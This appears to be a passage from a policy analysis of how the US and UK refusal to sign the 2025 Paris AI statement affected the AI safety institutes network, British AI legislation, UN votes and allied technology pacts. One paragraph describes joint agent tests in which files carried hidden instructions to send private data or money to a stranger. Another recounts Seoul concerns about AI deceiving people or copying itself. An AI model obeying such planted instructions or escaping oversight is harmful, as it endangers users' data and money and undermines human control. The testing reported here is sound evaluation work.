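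The American team scored the model at 82.7 on reading comprehension and the British team scored it at 73.3, mainly because the Americans had spent longer improving their instructions to the model. Differences this large matter if governments want to rely on each other's results, because one institute might conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill that another, with better instructions, would have found. The members knew that the mathematics and reading questions were probably too easy for current models, but used them to practise working together.

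The second test dealt more directly with safeguards. Members translated prompts into ten languages, creating 6,000 new prompts, and used AI models to grade the answers. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found grading mistakes, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain also ran 40 hacking tasks and more than 100,000 cybersecurity prompts on an open-weight model. This time the members agreed on their instructions and software beforehand, which saved them much of the checking they had needed in November.

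The third test, on AI agents, was the most ambitious. An agent plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest contained a trap, such as a password in a list of tweets to post. Members translated the roughly 160 tasks from English into eight other languages.

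The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the time in English. The two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversation instead of tools, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. The two models that acted as judges disagreed with human reviewers on 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

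For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The test environment had software faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so those faults may have caused some of the failures.

Members ran their largest and most safety-relevant exercise after the United States and United Kingdom declined to sign. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reported on it in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. Every member except the United States took part, including eight that had signed the Paris statement and the United Kingdom, which had not. Nobody has explained the American absence, but Lutnick had converted the American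 institute into CAISI only the month before. The American role had already shrunk by the second test, which members prepared before the two countries declined to sign.

### British and American tests of frontier models

The network's joint tests mostly used models well behind the best available. The tests most relevant to frontier risk are those the American and British institutes carry out with leading companies. The EA Crux Project's timeline dates their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to November 2024. This cooperation continued after Paris. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described working with CAISI and AISI to find weaknesses in their systems and safeguards.

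These arrangements depend on agreements with the companies and on trust between the two governments. Neither government signed the Paris statement, so the refusal gave neither a reason to end the arrangements. CAISI's silence since the summer of 2026 is a greater threat, because outsiders can no longer tell how much testing it does. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems.

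### Who runs the network now?

The network's directors met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the results on 9 December. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The government attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The trade news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

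Three months later, Brookings wrote that the renamed American institute, CAISI, "still convenes" the network, which seems to contradict the British announcement. CAISI did host the network's San Diego meeting in December, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), but Britain has coordinated the group since then. Brookings is right that the United States remains involved, but out of date if it means that the United States still leads.

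Britain's position may be temporary. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* refers to its role as coordinator "in 2026", which could mean a one-year term. "Coordinator" also suggests less authority than "chair", the title the United States held in 2024, though the network gave neither role power to direct the other members.

NIST's stated reasons for US participation differ sharply from the mission statement the US approved in San Francisco in 2024. NIST says CAISI's participation is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and the centre promises to keep advocating for American interests. The 2024 statement referred to sharing the benefits of AI with countries at every stage of development.

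### Did the network narrow its mission?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to stating its current mission in the introduction to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guide to best practice.

| | Mission statement, 2024 | Best-practice guide, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations" | Recognised approaches to "measuring and evaluating advanced AI capabilities" |
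| Reason | To minimise harm and share the benefits of AI | To build trust and "support confident adoption" |
| Work | Research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of more countries | The science of evaluation |
| Intended users | Governments and society | Outside evaluators, and the businesses and governments that rely on them |

The members completed the guide in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside another research conference. In it, they advise independent evaluators on how to use existing tests that software can grade. They recommend that evaluators decide what question they want to answer, check that a test is neither too easy nor already in the model's training data, and compare automatic grades with human ones. To learn what a model can do, evaluators should also try to get its best performance. Much of this advice matches what the members had learned from their joint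 tests.

The guide leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out "uplift" studies, which measure whether AI makes a person better at a task, such as planning a biological attack. These methods are among the most useful for studying frontier risk. The guide explains how to measure a skill accurately, but not how to interpret the results.

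*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to agree on standards for the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. After San Diego, the members listed as unresolved the more basic question of whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning explanations of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm.

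There are good reasons not to overstate the narrowing. Under its old name, the network began with school mathematics. The guide says the missing methods may be covered later, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will next pay particular attention to agents. Members have also published on harder problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with testing complete products instead of the models inside them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the same series, recommends openness about methods but secrecy about test material on weapons and cyberattacks. French researchers advised evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and go deeper only if those find something. This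 work is useful, but it is mostly advice about testing, and the AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no new joint test.

The best argument for the new name is that it helped to keep the United States in the network. After Lutnick's attack on the old institute, American officials would have found it awkward to host a network of "AI Safety Institutes", and six months later they hosted the meeting that confirmed a different name. The Americans have also shaped the network's results. NIST says the consensus from San Diego reflects many of CAISI's efforts, and the 2026 guide builds most heavily on a draft NIST standard. If the other nine members had kept the old name and the United States had left, they would have lost a partner with pre-release access to models from most of the leading companies.

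No member has said publicly that this was the reason, however, and the old name no longer fitted the membership anyway. By then, neither the American nor the British institute called itself a safety institute, and the French body's name refers to evaluation and security. American participation has also been limited under the new name. CAISI's officials attend meetings and contribute text, but there is no sign that the centre has taken part in a joint test since the renaming. The members gave up a name that stated their purpose clearly, and the American government has since let CAISI run down.

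### Is there a link to the refusal?

Britain's refusal to sign and its institute's new name, which came three days later, probably both resulted from a decision to talk about security and stay on good terms with Washington. A government can hardly redesign an institute's remit in three days, so officials must have been planning the change before the summit. The decision also fits Britain's complaint that the Paris statement neglected national security.

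The change of administration is enough to explain what happened to the US institute. Trump revoked the order behind it in January, and in June Lutnick cited censorship and regulation as his reasons for changing the institute. Neither man's views depended on the Paris statement, and signing it would not have protected the institute, because the text did not mention American testing or promise money for it.

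The eight network members that signed in Paris remained willing to work with the two that did not, which suggests that the refusal did no independent damage. Five months later, all eight were working on a joint test that Britain helped to lead. In December, the network made Britain its coordinator at a meeting in the United States. France, whose statement the two had refused to sign, contributed tasks to the test and an article to the network's series.

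## Did the US and UK act together afterwards?

Britain and the United States were the only G7 countries that did not sign the Paris statement, but they have only occasionally taken the same side against the EU in international negotiations since then. Britain put off a law that would have bound American AI companies, and it joined several American technology agreements, though the EU has joined the main one too. Britain did not follow the United States in voting against the UN's new scientific panel on AI or in ending its support for the International AI Safety Report.

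| Date | Decision | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI | Let it pass | Let it pass | Welcomed it |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica, a pact on technology supply chains | Founder | Founder | Joined in June 2026 |
| February 2026 | UN vote on the panel's members | Against | Almost certainly in favour | In favour |
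| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Declined to back it | Backed it | Backed it |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| June 2026 | Declaration on AI Opportunity | Led it | Probably signed | Some members probably signed |
| November 2026 | Macron's Paris Call on AI safety | Did not sign | Did not sign | Three members signed |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology | Signed | Signed | No member signed |

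### The AI bill that ministers put off

The best evidence that Britain was accommodating Washington is that it never passed a planned law on AI testing. After Labour took office in July 2024, ministers drew up plans for a short bill that would have required companies to hand over large AI models for AISI to test. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to such tests voluntarily in November 2023.

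Ministers had meant to publish the UK's AI bill before Christmas 2024. Two weeks after the Paris summit, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that the bill would not reach Parliament before the summer, because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The paper relied on three unnamed Labour sources, one of whom said the bill was "properly in the background". Public statements at least confirmed a change. In December the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had suggested that the bill was well advanced, but in February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment".

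The bill missed its first deadline seven weeks before the Paris summit, and The Guardian traced the rethink to Trump's election in November 2024. One source said that officials had prepared a version months earlier. The delay and the refusal to sign the Paris statement therefore both seem to result from caution about Washington, rather than one causing the other.

The government has never confirmed that motive. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said it had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to JD Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. In a reply that Jackson quotes, the technology department promised legislation and a public consultation but did not mention the United States. Twycross repeated the promise in the July 2025 letter about the Paris statement, but added the condition that British legislation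 "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

The UK's AI bill still had not appeared a year later. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, covered cybersecurity, digital identity, facial recognition and closer alignment with the EU, but included no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators.

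Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by September. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that common international principles should come before further national legislation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

AISI still depends on companies' goodwill. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British protection against AI risks. One was the lack of any legal power to examine a model before its release, roughly the power the 2024 bill would have provided. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access, or that a company will act if AISI disagrees with its safety assessment.

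In December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the frankest explanation for the lack of a law. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. A Labour MP had voiced a similar fear at the time of the Paris summit. But the fear is about what American companies might do. Britain would depend on their models whichever party governed in Washington, and signing the Paris statement would not have reduced that dependence.

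The British government has not entirely ruled out compulsion either. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment piece on UnHerd, reports that the government then proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. American companies would be among those most affected, so pleasing Washington was probably not the government's only concern.

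That clause is difficult to reconcile with Reynolds's warning, and ministers may not have reconciled the two. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Technology agreements with Washington

Britain has also signed several agreements with the United States on the technology itself. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. That December they were among the seven founders of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists the other founders as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and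 Israel, none of which is in the EU.

The pattern was even clearer in November 2026, when Britain stayed out of Macron's Paris Call on AI safety and about a week later signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to prevent the misuse or unauthorised transfer of AI technology. The other signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

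This is the strongest case that the two countries acted as a bloc, but it is still fairly weak. Only three EU members signed the French call, so the other 24 stayed out along with Britain. In San Francisco, the US and UK were two of ten countries, and the list resembles a group of American partners in Asia and the Middle East, with Britain added.

Pax Silica later opened to Europe too. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the alliance, announced that Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had also joined (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). France at first opposed EU membership, so the main disagreement was among Europeans. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues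 that countries like Japan and South Korea support American projects by default because they have not built an alternative, even as they trust Washington less. The same explanation fits Britain, without assuming that it reached any special understanding with the US in Paris.

The two countries were also cooperating long before the Paris summit. In June 2023, under President Biden and Rishi Sunak, they signed the Atlantic Declaration, an economic agreement that covered AI and other new technologies. *UK Signs Atlantic Declaration* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the agreement also included Britain's plan to host the first AI safety summit. Their cooperation on technology therefore helped to produce the Bletchley meeting, and its continuation under Trump is weak evidence that the two had turned against Europe.

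If Britain hoped to earn better treatment by staying close to Washington, the results have been modest. The US suspended work on the Technology Prosperity Deal over a trade dispute in December 2025, the same month that Pax Silica began. By June 2026 the US had also restricted foreign nationals' access to certain advanced AI models. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, asked in the House of Lords how Britain would keep reliable access to them. According to Hansard, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, described British investment in AI hardware and home-grown companies but did not say that Britain had an exemption.

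That month the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The discussions included France, Germany and Italy, which had signed the Paris declaration, so the scheme was not reserved for countries that had refused to sign. Britain's real advantage is AISI's early access to unreleased models, which the institute obtained well before the Paris summit.

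### The United Nations votes

The US and UK took different positions at the UN. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed a commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August, created both. The panel was to have 40 experts assessing the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and the dialogue was to be a regular discussion among governments on how to govern it.

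The US could have forced a vote on the AI resolution but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. That text passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were clearly willing to stand alone, but they let the AI resolution through. The Trump administration thus tolerated, six months after Paris, one of the few concrete items in the statement it had refused to sign.

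In February 2026, when the General Assembly came to appoint the 40 experts to the UN's AI panel, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel and the related dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She did not criticise the experts' scientific qualifications.

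The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated.

Britain therefore did not vote against or abstain, and it was almost certainly one of the 117 countries in favour. Although 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, a British delegate was in the room and spoke about the result, and an Associated Press report in Newsday said that America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere had voted in favour.

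Britain's speech was guarded, though. The delegate said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence, rigour and ability to reflect different perspectives. He urged the experts to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Cyprus welcomed the panel more warmly on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Three founders of Pax Silica backed the EU's statement, but Britain spoke separately and took a position between those of the Europeans and the Americans, closer to the Europeans.

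The panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. The EU replied that it looked forward to their first report (*EU Statement*, 2026). The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in early July, the same week as the UN's annual AI for Good summit. The summit drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026).

British ministers treated the dialogue as a normal part of diplomacy. Two weeks before it opened, the Bishop of Leicester asked in the Lords whether the government was pressing other countries for common ways to label AI-generated content. Baroness Lloyd replied that Britain would use such dialogues, "including with the UN", to share its practice and develop global standards. This was mild support for a dialogue that American officials had called an overreach.

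### The International AI Safety Report

The US and Britain also disagreed over whether to back Bengio's expert review, which Britain commissioned and whose secretariat it hosts. The first full edition, in January 2025, listed the US Department of Commerce as a supporter. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the second edition, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Britain, China and the EU continued to back the review.

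The Americans' reason for withdrawing is unclear. They may have disliked the contents, which included evidence that AI systems now match or exceed experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons. Or they may have been leaving international arrangements in general, since the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Bengio gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to questions.

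The decision changed little in practice, because the report did not need American approval and came out on time. But it is better evidence of a break with Bletchley than anything that happened in Paris. The Paris statement hardly mentioned frontier risk, so refusing to sign it did not mean taking a position on the subject. The report is almost entirely about frontier risk, and the US had supported it a year earlier. In the same month, the US signed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk", so the administration was evidently willing to join other countries in a document about AI if it was not about the dangers.

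However, the G7 is a small exception. The G7 (2026) digital and technology declaration, which ministers agreed in Paris on 29 May, includes commitments on AI safety. At Évian in June, the leaders promised closer coordination on the risks as well as the opportunities of advanced AI. The US and Britain both belong to the G7, as do France, Germany and Italy. The Trump administration still seems willing to discuss AI safety within a small group of rich allies.

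### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

In June 2026 the US produced the kind of text it might have wanted in Paris. Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June. The declaration, formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about a page long. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment in data centres and AI models. They also say they will explore exporting AI technology together. The text does not mention the UN or contain the words "safety", "risk", "inclusive" or "sustainable".

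American officials described the text in more combative terms than it uses. Helberg said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China has promoted. Helberg had also told the Financial Times that the project would shape an American alternative to the Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). But the text does not commit signatories to reject the UN or repeal any regulation. A government could sign it and take part in the Geneva dialogue two weeks later without contradicting itself.

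Thirty-five countries signed the joint statement. Britain was probably one of them, because Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that all members of the alliance signed. The article is not entirely reliable on this point. It gives Pax Silica 35 members, apparently by confusing the joint statement with the Pax Silica Declaration, which had 25 signatories in August by ITIF's count. It also says that Bahrain signed the statement without being a member.

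If Britain did sign, this is weak evidence for a bloc, since the same reasoning would make Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signatories. Signing would show that British ministers were comfortable with a text about growth. They had already said so in their AI plans, published by Starmer in January 2025, which put innovation first.

### Burnham's disagreement with Trump

Since September 2026 the two governments have disagreed publicly about how to govern advanced AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". Hours later Burnham asked the same audience for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that the speech put him on a collision course with Trump.

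Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" and planned to seek a global AI deal through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He did not present the plan as a break with America. He called Britain America's closest ally, promised to deepen ties with the EU, and mentioned British work with China, India and Brazil. A broker has to be able to talk to all sides, so Britain has a reason to avoid provoking Washington whether or not it shares Washington's views.

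By the end of November the plan had a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims:

- keep AI systems under effective human oversight
- make developers more open about their systems and about incidents
- allow independent evaluation of the risks
- steer the technology towards beneficial uses.

Burnham told MPs that AISI had written to him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The institute also considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime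 Minister's Office, 2026) states the core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems.

British policy has moved back towards Bletchley with this emphasis on loss of control, while American policy at the UN has moved further away. A new prime minister and faster technical progress are enough to explain the British change. The change makes Britain's original complaint about the Paris text, which seemed weak after New Delhi, a little more convincing, although ministers made that complaint under a different prime minister.

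### Did Britain lose standing?

On the day of the refusal, Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader on safe AI. Two weeks later, a member of Parliament asked the government how it had assessed the effect on the country's international reputation. Feryal Clark's answer, published by Parallel Parliament, contains no assessment. Clark called Britain "a very close partner to France on all aspects of AI" and an eager participant in future summits, and listed bodies where it was still active, including the G7, the G20, the OECD, the UN and the Council of Europe. Twycross did not discuss reputation in the later letter either. Ministers may never have assessed the effect, or they may have decided not to publish what they found.

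There is no public evidence that any partner excluded Britain from a meeting, an agreement or a joint project because it had not signed, and no government has said that it trusts Britain less. The other members of the institute network, eight of which had signed in Paris, accepted Britain as coordinator ten months later. AISI staff continued to test models with European colleagues, and AISI is now offering to share its expertise with other G20 countries.

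Some of the evidence of Britain's good standing is weaker than it seems. The G20 presidency rotates, so Britain would have had its turn anyway. The Commons business committee calls AISI "internationally recognised", but the committee and the institute are both British. A loss of trust can also be hard to see from outside, because governments seldom announce that they have stopped consulting someone. Still, any damage has been too small to show in Britain's access to international work on AI.

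British critics have since found better reasons to doubt their government's commitment. In the Lords debate of June 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years earlier. He said voluntary commitments had clearly failed to hold governments or developers to account. Baroness Lloyd gave no date and stressed how much discretion the convention leaves to each country. Unlike the Paris statement, the convention would create legal obligations for Britain, and two summits have passed without Britain ratifying it.

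The missing AI bill may also weaken Burnham's position in 2027, because he will be asking other governments to agree on safeguards that Britain has not put into its own law. He wants the G20 to adopt the Manchester Compact at its summit that November, and he will need the EU, China and the Trump administration to accept the same text.

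## Did the refusal end a Western consensus, or show that it had already gone?

Before Paris, governments had agreed that frontier risk was serious and that they should study and test for it together. They had not agreed on what to do if a test found something alarming. This limited agreement was already weakening before the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. France had steered the summits towards other subjects in 2024, and Donald Trump had revoked the main American policy on AI safety three weeks before the summit. The refusal made an existing disagreement public, and most of what followed would probably have happened without it. Governments started to discuss frontier risk again in 2026, though in smaller groups than at Bletchley and with vaguer promises.

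### What had governments agreed on?

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risk, including at future "AI Safety Summits". But they left each country to develop its own policies, recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The EU could therefore write a law while the US relied mostly on promises from companies, and both would be keeping to the declaration.

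The next day, a smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU but not China, went further and met AI companies to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders accepted a growing role in making sure outside experts evaluate frontier models before and after release. They also planned to share the results, when it was safe, with other countries where companies would offer the models. The same eleven signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. If there was a Western consensus on frontier risk, this group held it, although three of its members are Asian.

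Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then gave two examples of severe risks, in a text reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join this agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

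| Text | Who agreed | China | Main point on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Catastrophic harm is possible, and countries should study it together |
| Leaders' statement on testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Outside experts should test models before and after release |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No | Safety institutes should cooperate |
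| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Governments should help to define severe risk |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies | Yes | None |

China signed at both Bletchley and Paris, so the broadest agreement, that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, was never only Western. The agreement on testing frontier models was much closer to a Western consensus, but the Paris statement has no passage on testing them, so the US and the UK did not reject that agreement by refusing to sign.

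None of these texts bound anyone. The signatories had not settled where the thresholds for severe risk lay or who could stop a company from releasing a model that crossed one. At Bletchley, leaders made governments responsible for the overall rules in their own countries and developers partly responsible for testing, but did not decide who would prevail if an institute and a company disagreed about a model. In its summary of the meeting, the UK Government, as chair, announced a "shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". It was describing agreement about the problem, and governments had postponed the harder decisions to Seoul and then to Paris.

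### What had already changed before the summit?

France had dropped "Safety" from the summit's name by 21 May 2024, earlier than most accounts of the Paris dispute suggest. In the Seoul Declaration of that date, the leaders wrote that they looked forward to meeting at "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The governments of Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak therefore accepted the new name in writing more than five months before Trump won the presidential election.

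They did not necessarily accept that the meeting would drop safety. Ministers promised work on thresholds the next day, so they evidently expected an "Action" summit to have room for the subject. The Paris text contained no proposals on thresholds, but 21 of the 27 countries that had promised them signed it.

The second change was in Washington, where Trump won the election on 5 November 2024 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI after taking office on 20 January. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) says people had seen the order as the blueprint for American policy on AI risk at home and abroad. It describes the UK and the EU as "generally allies on AI governance" for the Biden administration, despite old disputes over European rules for American companies. It predicted that the new administration would care less about cooperation and leave "a vacuum in global AI safety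 leadership". The London think tank published the commentary three days before the summit and updated the page in March.

The Seoul Declaration is more direct evidence that the change was in the American government rather than in diplomatic language. In it, the Biden administration and the other signatories promised to promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable technology, and supported the UN's development goals. Nine months later, American officials reportedly objected to the same ideas in the Paris text. France had removed the warnings about catastrophic harm, but the language on diversity, the environment and the UN was not new.

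Between Seoul and Paris, the US and the UK were also the only two of the eleven to replace their leader with one from an opposing party. That explains much of the American refusal, but not the British one. Labour came to power planning a law on the most powerful models, so the change of party should have made Britain keener on frontier safety. Caution about Washington better explains Britain's refusal.

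### Europe's liability proposal

In the week of the summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI Liability Directive. The directive, proposed in 2022, would sometimes have let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused a victim's harm, so that the victim did not have to prove how a complicated system worked.

*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* lists JD Vance among the critics who complained before the Commission's decision, but his speech in Paris is unlikely to have caused it. The Commission announced the decision in its 2025 work programme, which takes months to prepare, and gave as its reason that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. European governments had also been worrying about investment for some time. Chatham House points to Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which harshly criticised the EU's ability to attract investment.

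The directive's withdrawal is better evidence that Europe was losing enthusiasm for regulation in general than that the West had given up on AI safety, as is sometimes claimed. The directive had little to do with frontier risk. It covered compensation after the event, for AI of every kind. The EU signed the Paris statement in the same week as the withdrawal, so signing evidently did not go together with stricter rules. In the summer of 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings, although the act's transparency rules took effect in August.

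### Would the later changes have come anyway?

The changes people most often connect with the refusal can be checked against what was already happening.

| Change after the summit began | Likely if both countries had signed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The EU drops its liability proposal, February 2025 | Yes | The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on it |
| Britain renames its institute, February 2025 | Yes | Only three days separate the refusal and the new name |
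| Britain delays its AI bill, February 2025 | Yes | Ministers had already missed their deadline before Christmas |
| The US turns its institute into CAISI, June 2025 | Yes | Trump had revoked the order behind the institute in January |
| The US votes against the UN panel's members, February 2026 | Yes | An earlier American promise to support the panel did not prevent the vote |
| The US stops backing the International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Probably | The Paris statement does not mention the report |
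| India's drafters leave "safety" out of the New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Less certain | An American signature in Paris would have given them wording to reuse |

If both countries had signed, Vance could still have made the same speech. Something similar happened at the New Delhi summit, where Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and the US then signed the declaration. Nobody took that signature as a return to the consensus at Bletchley, and an American signature in Paris after Vance's speech would probably have persuaded few people that the consensus had survived.

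The Trump administration would hardly have signed the text as it stood. To get an American signature, French and Indian negotiators would have had to remove the references to the UN and the environment, and perhaps the word "inclusive". The result would have been close to the New Delhi Declaration, adopted a year later. More governments would have appeared to agree, but on a text with even less in it. Britain had asked for more on security, so its government might also have found this text harder to defend.

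Britain could also have signed without the United States, which would then have been the only G7 member missing from the list. Commentators would probably have described an American exception instead of a divided West. Britain's signature would have changed opinion more than policy, since ministers were already worried about Trump before the summit.

Signing would probably have done Britain little harm. The risk was that the Trump administration would take offence and AISI would lose its access to American companies. But Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia all signed in Paris, and ten months later all four joined the US as founders of Pax Silica, so the administration evidently did not hold their signatures against them. Britain did have more to lose, because no other country's institute worked as closely with American laboratories.

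### Companies ask for rules

In his RUSI commentary after Paris, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident might make governments take AI risks more seriously. Such an incident had happened by July 2026. While OpenAI researchers were testing unreleased models, a breach exposed internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the breach set off the latest push for safety.

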